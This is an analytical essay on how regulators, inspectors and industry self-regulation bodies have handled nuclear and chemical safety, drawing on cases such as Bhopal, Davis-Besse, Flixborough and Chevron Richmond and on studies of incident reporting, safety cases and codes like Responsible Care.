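Suppose a technician opens the wrong valve, nothing happens, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will find out. If the company docks a week's pay for reporting the mistake, a technician who thinks only of money will report it only if the penalty for being caught hiding it is more than 20 weeks' pay. A regulator can encourage reporting by punishing concealment more heavily, detecting more hidden mistakes, or reducing the penalty for reporting.

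Reported injuries at large American factories jumped after the fines of the late 1980s, which suggests that heavier punishment for poor record-keeping can improve reporting. French inspectors can also review events that a plant decided not to declare and force it to declare them. But heavy punishment for the mistake itself gives people a reason to hide it. The managers who concealed the blackout at Kori 1 in South Korea had a lot to lose by reporting it.

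Aviation offers the best-known example of protecting people who report incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

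Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. The number of incidents can't have risen sixtyfold in a year, so nearly all the extra reports must describe events that would previously have gone unrecorded. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty to report.

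Canada's pathogens law similarly bars prosecutors, in most cases, from using an incident report to incriminate the person who made it. American law protects nuclear workers from dismissal for raising safety concerns, which gives the NRC a second source when a manager would rather stay silent. The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024 about reactors, other users of nuclear materials and their suppliers, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*.

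### Reports need someone with the power to act

The French study of local scrutiny looked at commissions of elected officials and knowledgeable residents. Since 2006, these commissions have been able to investigate safety questions at a plant and inform the public, but they have no direct power over its managers (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017, *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*). The 2020 study used French records, going back to 1978, of deviations from safety, radiation and environmental standards.

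The study shows that better reporting did not bring a large, direct improvement in safety, which suggests that public pressure can make an operator more honest without making its plant safer. Reporting could still make the industry safer, because EDF is supposed to apply the lesson from one plant's report to all the others, and any estimate based on differences between plants would miss that benefit. The study also can't show what reporting achieves without a strong regulator, since every French plant had the same national regulator with the power to shut it down.

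Even with a strong regulator, a report may not lead to a lasting fix. *Événements significatifs* (2026), a presentation to the local commission at the Cattenom nuclear plant, describes how a worker handled a valve without checking the reactor number, and two reactors lost one of two parallel parts of a cooling system. A similar event had happened in 2022. The regulator, ASNR, asked the plant's operator, EDF, to reconsider the new event's severity rating because the earlier corrective measures had not worked. ASNR also judges that EDF generally analyses equipment failures and human errors well, but does not look deeply enough into causes that lie in how it organises work.

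Inspectors can find problems that operators overlook, and they can insist on repairs. In 2025, EDF found marks on X-ray films of welds at its Nogent plant, then realised that the marks were also visible on films from several earlier checks and that nobody had acted on them. The marks turned out to be harmless, but a reporting system could not have caught them, because the people who looked at the earlier films did not see a problem to report.

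Davis-Besse also shows what happens when a regulator has the reports and the power to act but hesitates. In 2001, after operators at other American plants had reported cracks in the nozzles on top of their reactor vessels, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency let it run until February 2002. When the owner inspected the vessel, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

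## Why were chemical accidents deadlier in some countries than in others?

The deadliest chemical accident in history happened in 1984 at Bhopal, where thousands of people lived beside a plant that no official properly understood. Britain and Italy had serious accidents in the 1970s, when their regulators were almost as badly informed, so location and luck explain part of the difference in deaths. Europe and the United States have since built very different systems of control, and nobody has shown that either prevents more accidents than the other. The most detailed statistics come from China, where listed companies with political connections had two to three times the death rate of those without.

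### What the state failed to do at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The contents overheated, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the city while people slept. The state government later confirmed nearly 3,800 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher.

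The company had neglected its own protections. The refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cold had been off for months, and the tower that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, but the Indian government rejected that explanation. Even if a worker did let water into the tank, working protections might have limited the leak.

Madhya Pradesh, the state that contains Bhopal, had 15 factory inspectors for more than 8,000 factories. Even if each inspector had visited one factory every working day, they would have needed over two years to visit them all. The two inspectors responsible for the Bhopal area were mechanical engineers who knew little about chemical hazards. The state had the power to inspect the plant under a national factory law dating from 1948, but it had almost nobody able to judge whether the plant was safe.

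There had been several warnings about the Bhopal plant. In December 1981, a phosgene leak killed a worker, and another leak a few weeks later sent 24 people to hospital. In May 1982, a team from the American parent company inspected the plant and warned that toxic material could escape. Later that year, a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, warned in several articles that the plant could destroy the city. The state's labour minister told the assembly that there was no danger. His inspectors could not have told him whether the journalist or the company was right, but a minister with a chemical engineer on staff might have asked for an investigation.

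The government also let the city expand to the factory walls. In 1975, a senior city official, M. N. Buch, asked Union Carbide to move the plant away from the population. He was soon in another post, and the company later made methyl isocyanate on the same site. Poor families settled next to the plant, and in 1984 the state gave many squatters legal rights to their land, which made it harder to move them.

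Nobody had prepared the city for a leak. Many people ran, some in the same direction as the gas. Lying down indoors with a wet cloth over the face would have protected them better. Doctors did not know which gas their patients had breathed or how to treat them.

An expert inspector might have noticed that the refrigeration was off, but the company could have switched it off again the next day. Keeping homes away from the plant and teaching residents what to do in a leak would have saved lives whatever its cause. Neither measure required much knowledge of chemistry, although somebody in government had to know that the plant held a gas that could kill people several kilometres away.

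### Flixborough, Seveso and the laws that followed

British officials did not know much about their dangerous factories either. A plant at Flixborough in eastern England, which made an ingredient of nylon, stored about 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, but its only storage licences covered 7,000 gallons of naphtha and 1,500 gallons of petrol. The plant exploded on 1 June 1974. Two months earlier, the company had found a crack in one of its six reactors and bypassed that reactor with a temporary pipe. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the people who designed the pipe drew it in chalk on the workshop floor without calculating whether it would hold. According to the official inquiry, the pipe gave way and released a cloud of hot cyclohexane, which ignited.

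At Flixborough, 28 of the 72 people on site died and 36 were injured, according to the OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025). Many more would have died on a weekday, when the offices were full. Flixborough was less deadly than Bhopal mainly because of the day of the week, the type of chemical and the plant's location among farms, where it had few neighbours. Inspectors contributed little to the difference.

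On 10 July 1976, a runaway reaction at a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released about six tonnes of chemicals, including roughly a kilogram of dioxin, one of the most toxic substances known. The dioxin contaminated 18 square kilometres. Nobody died at the time, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. Italian officials, like those in Bhopal, depended on the company to tell them what had escaped. The company was slow to report the dioxin, which is partly why the authorities took more than two weeks to begin evacuating residents.

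The OECD's report includes a table of accidents that prompted new laws. Some of its entries, with a few dates added, are below.

| Accident | Deaths | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, Britain, 1974 | 28 | Duty to notify the authorities of hazardous sites (1982) |
| Seveso, Italy, 1976 | None at the time | First Seveso Directive (1982) |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Thousands | Wider Seveso Directive; American Risk Management Program (1996) |
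| Piper Alpha oil platform, North Sea, 1988 | 167 | British offshore safety case rules (1992) |
| Longford gas plant, Australia, 1998 | 2 | Major hazard rules in the state of Victoria (2000) |
| Toulouse fertiliser factory, France, 2001 | 31 | Seveso rules tightened, including on land use (2003) |

Governments took six to eight years to legislate after the two accidents of the 1970s but only two years after Longford and Toulouse, probably because by then they could copy or amend an existing law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law two months after Flixborough, but a committee had already recommended its main ideas in 1972. The act led to a single national inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which began work in 1975.

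Two years before the Bhopal accident, the first Seveso Directive dealt with several of the failures later seen there. It required European governments to make operators report on their hazards, to organise inspections and to inform people living nearby. Italy, France and the other members had the same duties, whether or not they had suffered an accident.

The OECD's table of responses to Bhopal lists measures in the United States, Europe and Canada, including the Canadian chemical industry's own safety programme, Responsible Care, but omits India's. India passed an environment protection law in 1986, strengthened its factory law in 1987 and required emergency plans for hazardous sites in 1989. But *Review of global process safety regulations* (2017), which compares five jurisdictions including India and China, finds that developing countries enforced their rules less than developed ones did.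 This may be why the OECD warns against answering every accident with a new law. It says that better compliance and more effective inspection under existing law can also bring substantial improvements.

### Approval in Europe, audits in the United States

The current Seveso Directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, according to the European Commission. About 43 percent were "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances. Their operators must write a safety report, the chemical industry's version of a safety case, and the national authority must examine it. The authority must also stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

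In Britain, the operator also has to show that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose a valve costing £200,000 would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills ten people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent an expected 0.18 deaths (10 × 0.0009 × 20). If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £360,000, so the operator has to fit the valve.

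American law leaves much more of this judgement to the company. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a "process safety management" standard to protect workers. It requires a plant's safety programme to contain 14 elements, such as a hazard analysis and a system for maintaining equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which protects people outside the plant and covers about 13,000 sites. The company keeps its hazard analysis, and officials normally see it only if they audit the plant or investigate an accident.

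A fire in California shows how a plant can follow these rules and still be unsafe. On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, releasing a cloud of vapour that engulfed 19 workers and then caught fire. All the workers escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), found that Chevron's technical staff had recommended for ten years that inspectors check every part of such pipes. But the refinery's 2009 hazard analysis did not mention corrosion as a possible cause of a leak. It listed general safeguards, such as an effective inspection programme, but did not assess whether they worked, which the rules did not require.

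Under the British system, a specialist would have read the refinery's report and could have asked for proof that the pipes were sound. This would have helped only if the specialist knew about that kind of corrosion. Chevron's own experts knew about it, but their managers did not act on their advice, so a regulator would also have needed the authority to make the company act.

### Why safety reports need more expert officials

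In March 2014, CSB investigators visited Britain to see how inspectors used safety reports. One lead inspector told them he rejected almost every report the first time, according to the CSB's *Response to Board questions regarding the effectiveness of safety case* (2014). Specialists in areas such as process safety and human error each assessed part of a report, then met to agree on its deficiencies. The inspectors said arguing with the company about the report was more valuable than the report itself. They spent about 70 percent of their time on inspections and visited each refinery 10 to 15 times a year. The investigators already favoured this system and got most of their information from the regulator and the industry, so their account may be too flattering.

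Reviewing safety reports takes a lot of staff. The EU has 11,059 sites, and the 43 percent in the upper tier account for about 4,750 safety reports. Operators must review these at least every five years, which makes roughly 950 a year. If five specialists each spent ten days on a report, the reviews alone would take more than 200 full-time experts. The United States avoids this work by not reviewing hazard analyses in advance.

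Inspections add much more work. From 2019 to 2022, European authorities inspected 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 percent in the previous four years, partly because of the pandemic. They may inspect the others less often if they have systematically assessed the danger. Nine of the 27 governments reported banning operations at a total of 67 sites. The other 18 may have had no site that warranted a ban, or may not have inspected thoroughly enough to find one.

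European governments have also planned for accidents much more thoroughly than Madhya Pradesh had. By 2022, 96 percent of upper-tier sites had an emergency plan for the surrounding area or an official exemption. The directive requires authorities to test the plans every three years, but they had not done so for 21 percent of them.

The American system needs fewer experts, but still enough to carry out the audits. In 2007, the CSB found that OSHA was making only a handful of full process safety inspections across thousands of plants, according to ISHN, a trade magazine. OSHA then began a special programme of refinery inspections, which found more than 1,000 violations, but later dropped it for lack of resources.

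Penalties were also small. In April 2009, Washington state fined the oil company Tesoro $85,700 for 17 serious violations at its Anacortes refinery. A settlement that November cut the fine to $12,250 and the violations to three, and required a safety audit by an outside consultant, as Claims Journal (2010) reported. Five months later, a heat exchanger at the refinery burst and seven workers died.

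A country with few chemical engineers in government could therefore gain very little by copying the European law. Its officials would receive safety reports they could not challenge, and companies would learn to write whatever the officials would accept. Simple rules about how far plants must be from homes and how much hazardous material they can hold might achieve more, because an inspector with modest training can check them.

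### Did American refineries really lose three times as much?

Supporters of the European approach often say that American refineries suffer three times the losses of European ones. The figure comes from a June 2006 draft report by the reinsurer Swiss Re. A review of refinery safety for California's governor quoted it in 2013, and the CSB repeated it in its report on the Chevron fire.

According to the CSB, Swiss Re's "EU cluster" consisted of all of Europe plus Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states and Egypt, which have many different safety laws. An advocacy group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, says in *U.S. Industrial Safety Lags Alarmingly Behind Developed World* that losses in the rest of the world were similar to those in the cluster. If so, the figure shows that something was unusual about the United States, but it is not evidence that safety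 reports reduced losses, since most of the world did not use them.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The same group says the figure covers petrochemical plants and gas processing as well as refineries. In 2010, the Associated Press obtained a Swiss Re report that put American refinery losses at four times those elsewhere.

Insurers measure losses in money rather than deaths. An American refinery that is larger or insures more of its lost income will have bigger claims after an identical fire. Swiss Re looked at losses per refinery and per amount of oil refined, which accounts for size but not for insurance cover. A few very large accidents can also dominate the total, and the draft came only 15 months after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Swiss Re blamed the way American companies ran their plants, and said they were "pushing the operating envelope". Its opinion deserves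 some weight because it had seen the claims in detail.

American figures show that refineries are dangerous compared with other American plants. The EPA recorded 234 accidents at refineries from 2000 to 2010, more than in all of chemical manufacturing, although refineries were only about 1 percent of the sites in its programme. With roughly 150 refineries, that is about one accident per refinery every seven years. No European count uses the same definition, so this rate cannot be compared directly with Europe's.

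Jain and colleagues (2017) compared the two systems in *Regulatory approaches*, using data on major incidents, spills and deaths in oil and gas operations in the United States, Britain, Norway and Australia. They concluded that the data did not show either system to be superior, but the data were incomplete, so a real difference could have gone undetected. They noted that in several accidents the companies had identified the hazards correctly and then failed in day-to-day operation, which a better document would not have prevented.

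Figures from offshore oil are also inconclusive. The CSB reports that leaks of oil and gas fell in British and Norwegian waters under their safety case systems. But British leaks had started to rise again by 2014, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened under other rules. By contrast, the American engineer Nancy Leveson argued that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". But governments introduced safety cases offshore partly because platforms are dangerous, so a high accident rate there is weak evidence that safety cases fail.

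Europe's official numbers have problems too. The count of 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022 is probably too low because some reports arrive late. The Commission's report says that accidents in those years killed 40 people, but a chart on the same page adds up to 24. The text may include events that the chart leaves out, but the report does not explain the difference. Because the death toll is so uncertain, small differences between Europe and the United States mean little.

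### An investigator without the power to change the rules

The United States has an unusual permanent body, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), that only investigates chemical accidents. Congress created it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It can't fine companies or issue rules, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. It has no inspection record of its own to defend, which makes it easier for the board to criticise regulators. But in 2014 the CSB complained that OSHA and the EPA had adopted none of the rule changes it had recommended to them over the previous decade.

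The law provides for five board members, but *Incident Reports* (2025) listed three in January 2025, and the fourth volume of *Incident Reports* (2026), from 18 February 2026, listed two. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 had proposed closing the board, arguing that it duplicated the work of other agencies. OSHA and the EPA also investigate accidents, but if the board closed, they would be judging the effects of their own rules and inspections.

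The EPA adopted some of the board's ideas in 2024, in a rule called Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention. It requires some plants, including many refineries, to consider safer technologies, and requires a third-party audit after an accident. Companies have until May 2027 to meet most of the requirements. In March 2025, under the new administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. It is therefore too early to judge from this rule whether stricter American requirements prevent accidents.

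### Political connections and deaths in China

China had strict safety laws by the early 2000s and a national safety agency with the rank of a ministry from 2005. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) cites an estimate that Chinese workers nevertheless died at more than 20 times the British rate, and attributes this to weak enforcement. The national agency left most enforcement to local safety boards, which depended on local officials whose careers had long rested on economic growth.

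Fisman and Wang studied publicly listed Chinese companies in nine hazardous industries from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top managers had been a mayor or vice-mayor of the city, or an official of at least the same rank. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees a year, compared with 0.024 at the others. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is about one death every 14 months compared with one every four years.

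Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, so a simple comparison could mislead. Fisman and Wang also compared each company with itself over time. Suppose a chemical company hires a former vice-mayor who leaves three years later. Its location, main products and type of plant stay much the same, so they can't explain a higher death rate while he is there. In companies that gained or lost a connected manager, the death rate was more than twice as high when they had one.

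This method does not rule out the possibility that a company might hire a former official because it is about to start a large and dangerous project, which would raise the number of deaths even if the official did nothing. Fisman and Wang reply that investors would then have expected accidents, yet the shares of connected companies fell about 8 percent more than those of others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. This is a reasonable argument, but investors may also have been reacting to the likely loss of a useful manager. Fisman and Wang ask readers to treat their causal claims with caution.

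If connections kept inspectors away, connected companies should have had fewer recorded violations. In years without deaths, newspapers reported no major safety violations at connected companies, but reported them at 4.6 percent of the others. A gap this large could arise by chance about one time in nine, and newspapers miss most inspections, so this part of the evidence is weak.

The provinces' reforms are more informative. Provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules in 2005, which barred officials from promotion if their area missed its safety target. In provinces that introduced the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and 30 percent at others. Deaths were falling across China anyway, from 0.037 per 1,000 employees in 2008 to 0.011 in 2013, so the rules did not cause the whole decline. But after adjustment for this trend, the extra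 deaths at connected companies almost disappeared where the rules applied.

The rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths. Fisman and Wang used companies' own disclosures as well as government records, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. They also found that connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the rules came in, perhaps because the companies started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

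The study is better evidence about weak enforcement in general than about chemical disasters. Chemical companies were the largest group, with 124 firms, but construction firms had about half of the accidents that Fisman and Wang could date. Most accidents killed only a few people. The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale in August 2015, when a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin exploded, killing 165 people and leaving eight missing. The warehouse stood illegally close to blocks of flats, and one of its owners, the son of a former port police chief, admitted using his connections to get permits.

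Expert inspectors would not have been enough in Tianjin if their superiors could overrule them. Bhopal's inspectors did not know enough to find the danger, while inspectors of politically connected Chinese companies may have had no reason to look for it. Changing how governments promote officials costs much less than training chemical engineers, and Fisman and Wang's results suggest it can save lives where inspectors already know what to look for.

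### Can a score for national capacity predict accidents?

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have tried to measure directly how well governments control chemical hazards. For *Capacity building measures for chemical accident prevention and preparedness*, Baranzini, Wood and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 14 countries and territories near the EU, from Algeria to Ukraine. Ten replied in time, and the researchers turned their answers into three indices on a scale of 1 to 5.

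- The Limiting Factors Index averages eight ratings of obstacles, such as a shortage of trained staff or unclear responsibilities.
- The Capacity Building Needs Index averages seven ratings of what a country still lacks, such as a full list of its hazardous sites.
- The Capacity Robustness Index covers six areas, including resources, legal frameworks and relations with industry.

On the third index, where higher scores are better, only two countries scored above 4 and five scored below 3. Only three of the ten countries had a legal definition of a major chemical accident, and only three held regular meetings with industry. Four did not require inspections to address safety, and in most of the ten, inspectors' training in preventing chemical accidents was particularly poor.

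Nobody can yet use these scores to predict accidents. The researchers did not compare them with accident records, and they kept the countries anonymous, so outsiders can't make the comparison either. Every item counts equally, although a lack of trained inspectors may matter far more than a missing definition. The scores also leave out the companies' own competence, which made a large difference to how Japan's coastal nuclear plants fared in 2011.

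The authorities rate themselves, which can distort the ratings in either direction. Officials may overstate their achievements, or overstate their needs in the hope of EU help. An authority that has just begun to study its hazards may rate itself higher than an experienced one that knows how much it is missing. The government of Madhya Pradesh, for example, might have rated itself quite well in 1982, when its labour minister was sure that Bhopal was safe.

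A useful test would need outside experts to score many named countries, followed by at least ten years of deaths counted the same way in each. It would also need to adjust for income and for how many people live near hazardous plants. Governments have already agreed to similar outside reviews in nuclear power, where the IAEA sends foreign experts to review national regulators.

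## Could industry regulate itself?

Industry self-regulation seems to work only when somebody can punish members who ignore the rules. American nuclear operators, backed by a strong regulator, have inspected one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident, and this has probably made the plants safer. After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry adopted a code that for years had no compulsory outside checks or penalties. The code did not reduce members' pollution, and the evidence that it reduced their accidents is weak.

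### How nuclear operators inspect one another

President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island thought obeying the rules was not enough to keep a plant safe, and recommended that the industry set and police its own, higher standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. One of INPO's leaders told the NRC that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

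The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The utilities fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board. Its teams visit each plant and report where it falls short of INPO's standards. These visits were about 17 months apart, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

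The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. It grades each plant, and the chief executives hear one another's grades in private. It also sends its reports to the mutual company that insures the plants' property, and a bad grade can raise the premium. As a last resort, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

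Peer pressure can fail without a regulator that can shut a plant down. INPO, the industry's own safety body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC, the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The company's top managers left the following year.

INPO keeps its reports confidential. Its officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and push companies to defend themselves instead of improving. That is plausible, but confidentiality can also leave the public uninformed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

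A regulator may also leave too much to such a body. The NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants in 1981, then cut the number to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The cut may have been sensible, since NRC staff thought INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive. By 1991 GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

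INPO's achievements are hard to measure because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But here, as in the accident record, it is hard to separate INPO's effect from the effects of stricter rules and longer experience. INPO also misses things. Acid was eating through the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse for several years, so INPO's teams must have visited during that time, but neither they nor the NRC's inspectors found the hole.

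### A chemical code without penalties

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted Canada's Responsible Care programme in 1988. The industry needed to improve its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent.

Every member of the association had to accept the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. The code required companies to have programmes but did not set the results they should achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

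*Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian report, identified a collective action problem in this design. Every chemical company benefits when the industry's reputation improves, even if it spends nothing on improvements. The report argued for involving outside parties as well as the industry.

King and Lenox tested the code on 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that plants must report to the government and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's weighted emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

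Companies that joined Responsible Care already polluted more than similar companies, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the study, so this second test had little power to detect an effect. The safest reading is that the program did not speed up improvement. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the program had not caused.

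Companies choose whether to join, so any comparison with non-members is suspect. The worst polluters may join because they most need a better image. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by predicting membership from facts that should not affect a plant's pollution directly, such as whether its owner belonged to the trade association before the code existed. The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase attributed to membership equals about four years of average reductions. The method fails if early members differed in some other way that affects pollution, such as having older equipment.

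### Did the code prevent accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. But members' plants may be more dangerous to begin with, so the economists estimated how many accidents those plants would have had without the code. They concluded that the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent.

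This estimate is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant at all. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

The main model's estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the code. The second group is a subset of the first, so at least one of these figures is badly wrong, and both are used directly to calculate the estimated benefit.

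Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a reasonable explanation for why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents are expensive for the company, and closer attention from managers can prevent some of them cheaply. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and much of the pollution was legal. A voluntary code may therefore help companies make changes that are already profitable, but it does little to make them adopt unprofitable ones.

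In 2005, the association began requiring every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after this change, using 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no effect on emissions at 821 plants, although an earlier draft had reported a fall.

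The accident study can rule out a dramatic improvement, but it could easily have missed a modest one. A longer working-paper version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), covers only 150 accidents in 16 years. Members had 32 in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after it, while other plants had 59 and 36. With numbers this small, certification would have had to roughly halve members' accidents for the effect to stand out clearly from chance.

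The working paper also looked for an effect of the code itself on accidents between 1995 and 2010 and did not find one. Li and colleagues suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that other companies had caught up. The earlier estimate may also have been too high.

Plants with more past government inspections and larger fines had significantly fewer accidents afterwards. This seems to favour regulation by the state over regulation by the trade association, but officials often inspect a plant because it has just had an accident, and a period with few accidents is likely to follow anyway.

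### Does the profit motive protect safety?

Companies might not need a code if accidents cost them enough money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Economists were able to test whether such costs make owners more careful because, from the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to compete in the power market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

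*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell at the reactors with new owners, even though they generated more electricity. Hausman attributes this to the profit motive, which Benson also studied. A utility with controlled prices had less reason to avoid stoppages because it could often pass their cost on to its customers.

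Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the improvement was much smaller and less significant, and it disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised, but an effect that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. Lei and Tsai's results do not suggest that the sales made reactors more dangerous, which was the original worry.

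Neither side could measure the risk of a meltdown, the risk on which the owner's interest and the public's differ most. Suppose a sea wall would cut a plant's yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a meltdown would cost the owner $5 billion and the whole country $200 billion, the wall is worth about $2 million a year to the owner and $90 million a year to the country. If the wall costs $10 million a year, the owner will not build it unless forced to.

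Hausman (2014) accepts this point and adds that competition could improve safety only because the NRC was able to shut down unsafe plants. Without that threat, an owner could make money by running a dangerous plant. An owner who expects to close a plant soon also has less reason to pay for repairs.

### When self-regulation worked

The nuclear and chemical schemes differ in several ways at once, and two cases are too few to show which differences mattered most.

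| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 27 | 130 companies in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Case history |
| Shared reputational risk | Yes | Yes | Statistics for chemicals, case history for nuclear power |
| Real sanctions | Grades, insurance, referral to the NRC | None in practice | Statistics on a scheme without them, case history of one with them |
| A regulator ready to step in | Inspectors at every plant and power to shut it | Few expert inspections | Mostly case history |

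The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 27 members of INPO, few enough for their chief executives to know which company is lagging. It is much harder to keep track of the 160 companies in the chemical industry's scheme, and most American chemical companies did not belong to it.

Shared reputational risk helps explain why companies start such schemes. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. Both industries faced this shared risk, so it can't explain why their results differed.

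Devanney thinks INPO worked because American law makes every reactor owner help pay for an accident at any other reactor. This liability may strengthen INPO today, when each owner's share could exceed $150 million per reactor. But the limit per reactor was only $5 million in 1979, so the utilities probably founded INPO mainly because they feared another accident would end their industry.

The pollution studies show that a code without sanctions failed, but they don't show that sanctions would have fixed it. Outside certification did not measurably help. An auditor can report that a company has the right procedures, but someone has to punish the company if it ignores them. The evidence that sanctions work comes mainly from INPO's history. King and Lenox use that history to argue that informed outsiders should impose sanctions.

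INPO has inspired proposals for similar bodies in other industries. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered one for offshore drilling, and reformers have since proposed industry-run regulators for AI. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation.

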